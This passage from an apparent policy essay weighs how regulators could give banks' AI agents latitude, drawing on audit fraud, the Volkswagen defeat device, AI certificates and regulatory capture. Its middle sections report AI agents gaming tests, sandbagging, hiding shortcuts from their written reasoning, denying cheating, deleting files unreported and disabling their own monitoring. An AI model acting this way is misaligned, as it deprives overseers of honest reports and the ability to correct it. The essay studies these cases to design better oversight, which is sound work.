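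Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The engineers' own readings showed 59% over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A plant that passed its audit had at most a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for plants overall, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a pass.

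With the four changes, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The plants had good reason to expect consequences from an honest report, because the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

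Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues have other evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They argue that the changes support one another. A plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody repeats the readings, and even with occasional checks, auditors gain business from being known as lenient if plants still choose them.

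### Cheating the test itself

Volkswagen cheated on pollution tests that were accurate, unlike the often dishonest audits in Gujarat. Officials tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed sequence of speeds that manufacturers knew in advance. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million diesel cars had this kind of software.

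The laboratory test appeared to meet Spence's condition, because a dirty engine should have had difficulty passing. The software could make passing easy because the test was predictable. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. The EU has since added road tests to its approval process.

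A bank could do something similar without writing any software. If the supervisor always sent its forged invoices in the first week of the quarter, the bank could put extra staff on payments that week. An AI agent may also behave differently when tested, even if no one at the bank intends it.

### The penalty on self-knowledge

A bank can also look well governed by not finding out what its agent does wrong. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors closely can't plausibly claim ignorance of a breach, and may also have to intervene. The incentive not to monitor is strongest when monitoring would reveal the harm too late to prevent it but early enough to prove the firm responsible.

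Suppose a bank's lending agent has been unlawfully turning down some applicants, and the fine would be £1m. If the bank doesn't investigate, there is a 10% chance that somebody else discovers the problem, so the expected fine is £100,000. If it does investigate, the evidence sits in its own files, and the chance that a regulator finds it rises to, say, 50%, so the expected fine is £500,000. The bank still has reasons to investigate, since it can stop the harm before it grows, but doing so adds £400,000 to its expected fine for the past breach.

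The usual answer is to protect firms that report themselves, as the US Environmental Protection Agency and Texas do, but the protection has to be generous. A bank that reports the breach is certain to pay, whereas one that doesn't know about it has only a 10% chance of paying, so the reduced fine has to be below £100,000, a discount of more than 90%. A 50% discount would not persuade a bank to give up its ignorance. If the regulator ran its own tests and raised the chance of discovery to 40%, a discount of just over 60% would be enough. Regulators that inspect more can therefore offer smaller discounts.

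Such a large discount weakens deterrence for firms that already monitor. The bank in the example would have expected to pay £500,000 for the breach and now pays less than £100,000, so it has less reason to prevent the next one. The regulator can limit this effect by refusing protection for deliberate or repeated breaches and by making the bank compensate the applicants in full.

Protecting people who report problems may also prevent the regulator from using their reports to judge firms. In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People report candidly because the regulator can't hold the reports against them, but this also means it can't use the reports to decide which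 airlines deserve more freedom. A regulator of AI agents would face a similar choice between using reports to learn what goes wrong across the industry and using them to grade individual banks.

Several regulators may also be interested in the same evidence. Reed and colleagues give the example of bias that a firm finds through monitoring required by the FCA. The finding could reveal breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. A 90% discount on the FCA's fine would be worth much less to the firm if another regulator fined it in full, so the regulators would have to agree on the protection in advance.

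A regulator can also penalise a failure to monitor, just as management-based rules let it penalise a failure to plan. But it then has to judge whether the monitoring is good enough, and a bank could satisfy a crude rule by collecting logs that no one reads.

### AI certificates

Two certificates are obvious candidates for a regulator that wants a ready-made signal. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, a newer private standard, covers AI agents. Fini, which sells AI agents, recommends AIUC-1 to buyers who want assurance about an agent's behaviour, and certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 to those who want assurance about the company running it.

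An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects, audits itself and corrects what it finds. These checks are sensible and overlap heavily with the four tasks of governance, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for an agent. The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a bank could certify the management of its customer-service chatbot and leave out the payment agent.

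The workplace safety certificate OHSAS 18001 had a similar design to ISO/IEC 42001, and certified workplaces had fewer injuries. ISO/IEC 42001 may also be informative, but regulators have no equivalent of injury counts to test it against. If certification let a bank drop human approval, the bank would also have more reason to game it than most employers had to game a safety certificate.

The AIUC-1 standard involves testing the agent itself. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to audit against the standard, says auditors review the live system's code, settings and logs, then send the agent thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for a service that helps firms with the standard. Auditors review a firm's controls once a year and repeat the technical tests at least every quarter. This process should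 be harder for a poorly governed firm to fake than a set of documents, and the quarterly tests give auditors a chance to catch an agent that has changed since the last review.

Firms with the same AIUC-1 certificate may have very different safeguards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* notes that the standard sets objectives, such as preventing an agent from taking unauthorised actions, without specifying how to enforce them while the agent is running. One firm might rely on written instructions that the model can misinterpret, while another might use separate software that blocks forbidden payments.

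If the company that sells the agent holds the certificate, the tests may also leave out much of what matters at the bank, which still decides which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can pay and whether anyone reads the logs. The two certificates could complement each other, because one covers the agent and the other covers the organisation around it. Neither is designed to show what would happen if a dozen banks' agents reacted to the same rumour.

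Auditors may also have an incentive to be lenient, because the firm that wants either certificate usually hires its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Outside accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, but the company behind AIUC-1 accredits that standard's auditors itself. AIUC-1's auditors include established firms, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same combination of adversarial testing and a structured audit, but established auditors also have an interest in keeping their clients.

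The company tries to address this by linking the certificate to insurance through Lloyd's of London. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with the company's co-founder and an auditor, discusses how this changes the incentives. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent fails should want strict audits, because lax ones lose it money. This is better than relying on the auditor's conscience, but the insurer cares only about losses the policy covers, up to its limit, and the policy probably wouldn't cover a run on another bank.

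A regulator that wanted to base latitude on either certificate could use the Gujarat method. It could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on deployers, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Two honest teams can give an AI agent the same task and get different results, so repeating the tests would be harder than in Gujarat, where the engineers could put their instruments in the same chimney.

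## What is hard to verify about AI agents

The third premise, that a regulator can tell good governance from its appearance, could fail even if the bank with tested controls is honest. Suppose the bank wants its payment agent to act without approval, so it gives the regulator the results of its tests with forged invoices, the agent's logs and the records of its shutdown drills. This evidence could still mislead the regulator, because the bank itself may not know how its agent will behave.

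### Tests and real work

An AI model may recognise a test without being programmed to do so, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the official emissions test. The model has learned from huge amounts of text, some of it about AI tests, and developers train it partly on artificial tasks. If a test includes a forged invoice from an implausible supplier, the model may recognise it as another artificial task and may check it more carefully than it would a forged invoice in real use.

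Developers now look for this problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether the model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that underperformed in that assessment would look safer than it is. A bank has the opposite worry, that its agent will be more careful in the test than afterwards.

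The best partial remedy is to test the agent on real work. The bank can run it on real invoices for a few months while employees still approve every payment, as Utah's doctors first approved each prescription renewal. The bank can then mix in forged invoices, so that the agent has little besides the forgery to identify them as tests. Neither method fully shows how the agent will behave once employees stop approving payments, because it may be able to tell whether a person is still checking.

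Even if an agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, its average score can hide how inconsistent it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, those five succeeded on only 86% of the groups on average, and one of the weaker models succeeded on 19%.

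If mistakes were spread at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular questions. A few kinds of invoice may likewise cause most of the errors by the bank's agent, and once the bank finds them, it can send those invoices to an employee. But if its tests leave out those kinds, a high score means very little. Scanned invoices are an obvious candidate, since errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

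These figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. On the other hand, each question needed a single answer, whereas an agent has to complete a chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps correctly only about 82% of the time, unless it notices and corrects some of its mistakes.

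### The choice of model

An agent's behaviour also depends heavily on which model the bank buys. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

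The developer's name also doesn't reliably indicate how often a model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Two banks with the same payment caps, logs and shutdown drills could therefore have very different agents. An assessment based only on each bank's organisation would give them the same grade. Choosing a model carefully seems to be part of good governance, so the regulator should ask the bank what it compared and why it chose as it did. The bank would still need its own tests, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not about paying invoices, which may offer an agent fewer or different shortcuts.

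### What the agent's records leave out

A bank's logs can contain its own systems' record of what an AI agent did, such as which files it opened and which payments it made, as well as the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. A supervisor might hope to learn from that reasoning why the agent acted as it did. Reed and colleagues warned that such explanations may not match the real decision, and their warning has since gained some support from Google.

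*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. The model came to mention shortcuts less often in its reasoning, so anyone who judged it by that reasoning would have thought it was improving, but signs of shortcuts in the work itself rose by 26%. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, because in a comparable run where it did not apply to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. A reader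 of the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and at most 64% by the end.

Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help much. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The bank should therefore rely mainly on records that the agent does not write, such as the payment ledger and suppliers' accounts of what they received. The agent's reasoning is still useful to investigators, because a mention of a shortcut is good evidence that the agent took one, though the lack of a mention is poor evidence that it didn't. A regulator should not give more latitude to banks whose agents rarely mention shortcuts, because banks would then have a reason to buy models that don't disclose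 them.

Records of an agent's actions are reliable only if the agent can't interfere with the system that makes them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought this could be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

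A governance auditor who only read documents would probably have found a monitoring policy, a monitoring system and people responsible for both, whether the audit took place before or after the agents weakened the system. The auditor might even have noticed fewer alerts and taken this as a good sign. To discover the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the monitor's current settings with the approved ones, or trigger an alert on purpose and see whether anyone responded.

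A bank can do both of these things every day, and it can run the monitor on a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. The regulator can check these arrangements fairly easily, and they are much better evidence than the policy.

### A model that changes

Even if the bank's evidence is good on the day it applies, that evidence may soon be out of date. The developer may update the model, or the bank may give the agent new instructions or access to another tool. An unchanged agent can also become less reliable as fraud patterns shift.

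Mills counted more than 20 leading models released between late 2025, when he began his review, and July 2026. New models also came out during Kelly and colleagues' study. They finished writing their questions in late July, and by the time they published in November, 16 of the 18 models they tested were newer than the questions. They had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash, new that summer, because Google retired it and began redirecting requests to its successor before they could test it. A bank that had built its agent on Gemini 3.5 Flash could have found the agent running on a different model.

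Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) explain in *The Agentic Regulator* that banks traditionally check a model's assumptions, code and performance once before using it, then review it periodically. They argue that this is inadequate for agents, whose behaviour can change between reviews, and that banks need to monitor them in real time.

A bank can keep some control by having its supplier agree to provide a fixed version of the model and give notice before replacing it. The bank can then run the old and new versions on the same invoices and review every case where their results differ. Until the new version passes, employees can go back to approving payments. The regulator could agree on such a procedure with the bank in advance, as the FDA does with makers of medical devices, so the bank doesn't have to apply again after every update.

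But the bank cannot keep a fixed version forever. Developers retire old models, and an old one may lack protection against newer kinds of attack. If the developer gives a month's notice and the bank's tests take three months, the bank must either have staff handle payments for two months or use the new model before it has finished testing it. If the bank had used its latitude to dismiss its payment staff, it would have only the second option.

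### What the supplier knows

The bank knows how it uses the agent, but the developer and other suppliers know more about how the agent works. Reed and colleagues explain that a bank may never hear about a risk from earlier in the supply chain, because a supplier may keep it secret for commercial reasons or may not have noticed it. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a model that is harmless as a research assistant may be dangerous once another company connects it to a payment system.

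The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the models, and to give information to companies that adapt them. That information is generic, though. Reed and colleagues note that a developer can document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

Voluntary promises have been less dependable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported that it then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the document that usually contains this information. Google DeepMind replied that the model had been tested before release, but a bank using it at the time would have had to take that on trust. Google's 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is far more extensive, but its assessments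 cover dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it is of limited use to a bank that wants to know how well the model handles invoices.

An outside auditor could in principle find out what the bank can't, but only if the developer cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate. Two of them were from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI chose the range of dates they could examine. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope.

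The researchers' first visit lasted two days. When they reported gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set, which METR thought greatly strengthened the work. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. The access was probably generous by industry standards, but OpenAI could have refused it at any stage. An auditor working for a single bank would have far less bargaining power than METR.

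The FCA's rules on outsourcing suggest a way to give auditors more power. They require a firm to ensure that its supplier discloses any development that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the FCA, and gives the firm, its auditors and the FCA access to the data and premises they need. Ordinary IT suppliers adapted to these rules, but Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist them, because those suppliers won't want to make promises about agents whose behaviour they can't predict.

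The UK can also regulate a few suppliers directly. The Treasury may designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then assess itself every year and take part in exercises that simulate failures. Regulators also review it annually. Reed and colleagues think all the major model developers will become candidates for designation as banks come to depend on them. But most of these developers are foreign, and their governments may object to the designation.

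Reed and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine what they learn from banks and suppliers. They suggest that the law might require the big AI providers to do this analysis instead. That would put suppliers in charge of judging the risks of their own products, and Microsoft, one of those providers, funded the research. Regulators would still need a way to check the results, which would take the expertise they may lack.

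### Failures that banks share

Suppose 20 banks each run a payment agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more agents fail in the same year is less than one in 700,000. If all 20 agents use the same model and the failures come from a flaw in it, there is a 1% chance that all 20 fail together. Each agent's chance of failure is 1% in both cases, so a regulator that assessed the banks one at a time would give them the same grades either way.

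The banks may not know which of these situations they are in. Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, warns in *Frontier and agentic AI* that a varied set of direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same models, and that no single firm can fully assess this. Two banks might buy their agents from rival companies that both rent the same model. Using different models would help, but perhaps less than it seems, because models trained on overlapping data may arrive at similar strategies without any coordination, as Reed and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, agents at a dozen firms might all have withdrawn their customers' deposits even if their models had come from several developers.

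Careful choices by individual banks can make the problem worse. If every bank studies the available tests and picks the model that cheats least, the whole industry will depend on one developer. The regulator could reasonably approve each choice and still end up with a more fragile system. The DFSA paper describes a similar problem in a crisis, when actions that protect one institution can amplify the disruption if many institutions take them at once.

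Governance tiers can't solve this, because no bank can show that its agent is safe in combination with everyone else's. The regulator needs information about the whole industry, and could start with a register of the models behind every bank's agents, including those inside products from other companies. Mills warns that regulators may otherwise have little idea how concentrated the market is until something fails.

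A regulator could also test many banks' agents together. Reed and colleagues report that Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests. In one such test, the regulator might show copies of every firm's agent the same false report about a bank and add up how much money they would try to move. If the total is dangerous, the regulator can lower the limit for all firms, whatever their governance tier.

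### Checks that are possible only with agents

Banks have never had perfect evidence about their employees either. A supervisor can't know what a payment clerk is thinking, and clerks tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. Reed and colleagues suggest that the most workable standard for an AI system is to do the job no worse than a person would. They note that firms already accept the risk of an employee going rogue.

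In some ways an agent is easier to check than a clerk. The bank can record every document it reads, every tool it uses and every payment it makes. When a payment goes wrong, an investigator can give a copy of the agent the same information and rerun the decision a hundred times, whereas a clerk can't make the same decision afresh a second time. The copy may not always give the same answer, but the investigator can see how often it makes the mistake. A mistake that appears in two runs out of a hundred calls for a different response from one that appears in ninety.

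The bank can also test its agent on a scale impossible with people. It can send a copy of the agent 10,000 forged invoices overnight, including the tricks fraudsters have recently tried on other banks, and repeat the test after each update. If the agent fails, the bank can correct the instructions in every copy at once, whereas retraining a department takes weeks and has uneven results.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, proposes that the system produce evidence for each important action. Before the agent acted, the system would check whether the bank's rules allowed the action. It would then record the agent's assumptions, who approved the action and what happened afterwards. The check and these records would go into one certificate that an auditor could replay later, even if the bank had changed supplier. Wang argues that the deployer should make the final decision about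 an action, because it knows its contracts and approval rules and bears the consequences. The developer knows the model but not the circumstances in which the agent acts.

If such certificates worked, an honest bank could give a sceptical regulator a much better answer. But Wang compares policies and does not measure how well the certificates perform in use. A complete record of past payments can't show what an agent would do with a kind of invoice it has never seen. The certificate's assumptions may also come from the agent's own reports, which would have the same weakness that Google found in written reasoning.

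The comparison with employees is also limited because a flaw in an agent is present in every copy the bank runs, whereas a rogue clerk is one person whose colleagues can stop the payments if they notice something odd. The bank can test an agent more thoroughly than a clerk, but it stands to lose more if the tests miss a flaw.

### Continuous supervision by AI

No human supervisor could read all the records that agents produce, but another AI system might. Mills wants the FCA to move away from occasional reviews based largely on documents. The FCA's own AI would sort firms' submissions, test their evidence against its expectations, draft requests for more information and monitor results across firms in near real time. He argues that when an update changes how a widely used model behaves, each firm may see only signs too weak to prompt action.

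Some invented figures show why this is plausible. Suppose each of 30 banks makes 10,000 agent payments a month, and about ten at each bank go wrong. An update to the model they all use then raises the average to 12. A bank that sees 12 errors has no reason for alarm, because chance alone would produce 12 or more in about three months out of ten. But the regulator would see 360 errors across the industry instead of the usual 300, and chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one month in a thousand. The regulator could warn all 30 banks before any of them had noticed a problem.

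Kurshan and colleagues propose a more elaborate system for finance. Small control programs beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and each firm would have its own layer of oversight above them. The regulator's agents would look for dangerous patterns in anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would provide a further check. Anonymity might make firms more willing to share data. But the regulator could then use the data only to find problems across the industry. It couldn't use them to decide which bank deserves more latitude, much as the American aviation regulator can't grade airlines from confidential safety reports.

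Supervision by AI would also have some of the problems it is meant to solve. Banks and regulators rely on a few suppliers, and Kurshan and colleagues warn that this leaves both banks' and regulators' models vulnerable to attack. If the FCA used the same model as the banks, it might miss the same forged invoices. A regulator can reduce this risk by choosing a different model and checking samples by hand.

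The data may be a greater obstacle. Mills accepts that firms would have to supply more structured information, and that small ones may need simpler systems or more time. Even a perfect supervisory system would depend on what the banks count. If a bank doesn't look for wrong payments, its reports to the FCA won't show them, even if it reports every minute instead of every quarter. The regulator would therefore still need to run its own tests alongside continuous monitoring.

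Mills would let the FCA's AI prepare an intervention but not carry it out, so that human supervisors remain responsible for the decision. This is sensible when errors build up over weeks, but it may be too slow when agents can empty a bank in a morning.

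## Regulatory capture and unequal treatment

The fourth premise is that human supervisors will withdraw latitude when they should. If they keep the final decision about a bank's agent, they have to be willing to decide against a bank they may have worked with for years. The supervisors of Northern Rock and Bear Stearns didn't withdraw latitude when they should have, and a common explanation for such failures is that regulators end up serving the firms they regulate.

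### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of the regulated industry rather than the public's. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and benefit from it, often because it keeps competitors away. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline into the American market since its creation in 1938. Each existing airline gained a great deal, but individual passengers lost too little to organise against the policy.

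Stigler's approach makes capture easy to allege, because almost any rule benefits some firm. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard. A critic has to say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy repeatedly moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The critic also has to show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Neither incompetence nor an honest mistake shared by regulator and industry counts as capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the regulation still does some good, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it.

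An industry can gain this influence in several ways. The most familiar is self-interest, as when a supervisor hopes for a job at the bank. Another is dependence on the industry's expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance of AI turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Supervisors may also share the industry's outlook because they have similar backgrounds or admire the people they supervise, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. A ban on taking industry jobs would help with self-interest but not with ignorance or admiration. Capture through ignorance or admiration is also hard to prove under Carpenter and Moss's standard, because both can bias a regulator without anyone intending it.

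The effect on enforcement is much the same in each case. In Scholz's pollution game, a captured regulator stays flexible even when the factory evades the rules. The factory then pays $1 million a round instead of the $3 million it would pay under a strict regulator, so it could spend almost $2 million a round keeping the regulator friendly and still save money.

### Granting latitude one firm at a time

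Suppose dropping human approval is worth £500,000 a year to each of 20 banks. If the regulator can only change the rule for everyone, a bank that lobbies for the change bears the cost while its 19 rivals share the benefit, so each bank would prefer to leave the lobbying to the others. If the regulator decides bank by bank, the bank that lobbies gets the permission for itself.

The decision is also harder for outsiders to follow. A regulator usually has to publish a draft rule and invite comments, but it would judge one bank's controls after months of private meetings, using evidence no one else has seen. Rivals might object, though they would more likely ask for the same treatment. But a bad decision about one bank does less damage than a bad rule for all 20.

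Withdrawing permission is harder than refusing it. Refusal at the outset would have cost the bank £500,000 in the first year. If the bank has since dismissed its payment staff and would have to spend £300,000 to replace them, losing the permission costs it £800,000, so it will fight harder to keep the permission than it did to get it. A supervisor can refuse an application because the evidence is thin, but to withdraw permission it may have to show that something has gone wrong, and perhaps admit to a false pass. Withdrawal also causes visible payment delays, while the fraud it prevents goes unseen. Rules that reduce latitude automatically would take some of this pressure off the supervisor.

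### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own unit for this under the Organization Designation Authorization scheme. The scheme is in effect a governance tier, because a company qualifies by showing that it has suitable staff, facilities and experience, and the FAA approves its procedures. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

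The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents from the unit reported experiencing undue pressure.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, let it move the tail surface about four times as far, and had it act on a single sensor's reading. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator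 sessions. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the several decades the fleet would fly, or one every two or three years. The FAA expected the fix much sooner than that. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March, after most other major regulators.

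The evidence that this was capture is mixed. The best evidence for it comes from a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, which found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. In one case, the specialists had wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a failing engine. But the deception about MCAS suggests that the FAA was not captured, because Boeing would have had little need to deceive a regulator it controlled.

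The FAA's dependence on Boeing better explains the MCAS failure. A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process, and defended delegation as a sound way to use scarce expertise. Both could be right, because the established process let the FAA delegate work that it didn't understand well enough to check.

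Congress changed the scheme in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the company faces penalties for interfering with them. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself before delegating work on them. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation against its members harder but not impossible, since the company could still affect their pay.

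The FAA had also taken back the final sign-off on each new MAX in November 2019. In September 2025 it returned part of this job to Boeing, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This should let the FAA compare Boeing's decisions with its own. A financial regulator could restore a bank's latitude in the same way, by having employees approve the agent's payments every other week and checking whether they catch errors the agent would have let through.

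### Close relations without capture

Regulators can be close to firms without becoming lenient. For *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite measured how far Australian nursing-home inspectors identified with the industry, how much they sympathised with the problems of individual homes, and how tough they were about enforcement. These attitudes were only loosely related, which suggests that capture is not a single condition that makes inspectors both sympathetic and lenient. The study found limited support for the idea that inspectors who had worked in the industry would favour it.

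In later work on the same inspections, Makkai and Braithwaite found that compliance improved most where inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect. It got worse where inspectors humiliated managers or simply tolerated poor standards. A regulator that kept its distance to prevent capture might therefore lose one of its better ways to improve compliance. But a nursing-home inspector can walk into a bedroom and see whether a resident is tied to a chair, while a bank supervisor examining an AI agent depends much more on what the bank explains.

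American banking provides similar evidence. State and federal supervisors take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how they grade the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Concern for the local economy and differences in resources seemed to contribute to the state supervisors' leniency, but the hope of an industry job did not explain it.

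### How AI companies influence policy

The most systematic evidence on AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, who held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI. These came up most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews |
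|---|---|
| Shaping which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers get | 9 |
| The industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that companies would seek weak rules or none, which is the reverse of Stigler's concern. One feared that companies would get legislators to move duties from developers to deployers. That would be a problem for the proposal, because a bank would have to demonstrate control over risks that its supplier understands better.

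The study records perceptions from a small sample that included no one then working for a developer of general-purpose models. It also covers policymaking, and offers little evidence on whether a supervisor would withdraw permission from a particular bank. Wei and colleagues got 14 different goals when they asked what AI regulation should achieve, so Carpenter and Moss's first step, saying what the public interest requires, would already be contentious. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* they describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

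A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it is to settle a charge of capture. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, set out principles for a federal law on the most powerful models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that those costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

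Much of the argument is about where the law would start to apply. The bill under discussion covers models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's objection that the leading models take about 100 times as many. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an October post in which he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime.

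Amodei's side has a fairly good answer about start-ups. Under the proposal in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, a developer would be covered only if it passed the computing threshold and also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Most start-ups do neither, though a successful one could reach either figure. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further passages that fit badly with the charge of regulatory capture. In them, Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and would not let a company escape liability by pointing to its compliance. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite. Amodei also wrote on X that equating regulation with capture is "overly simplified", since many people see regulation as a constraint on corporate power.

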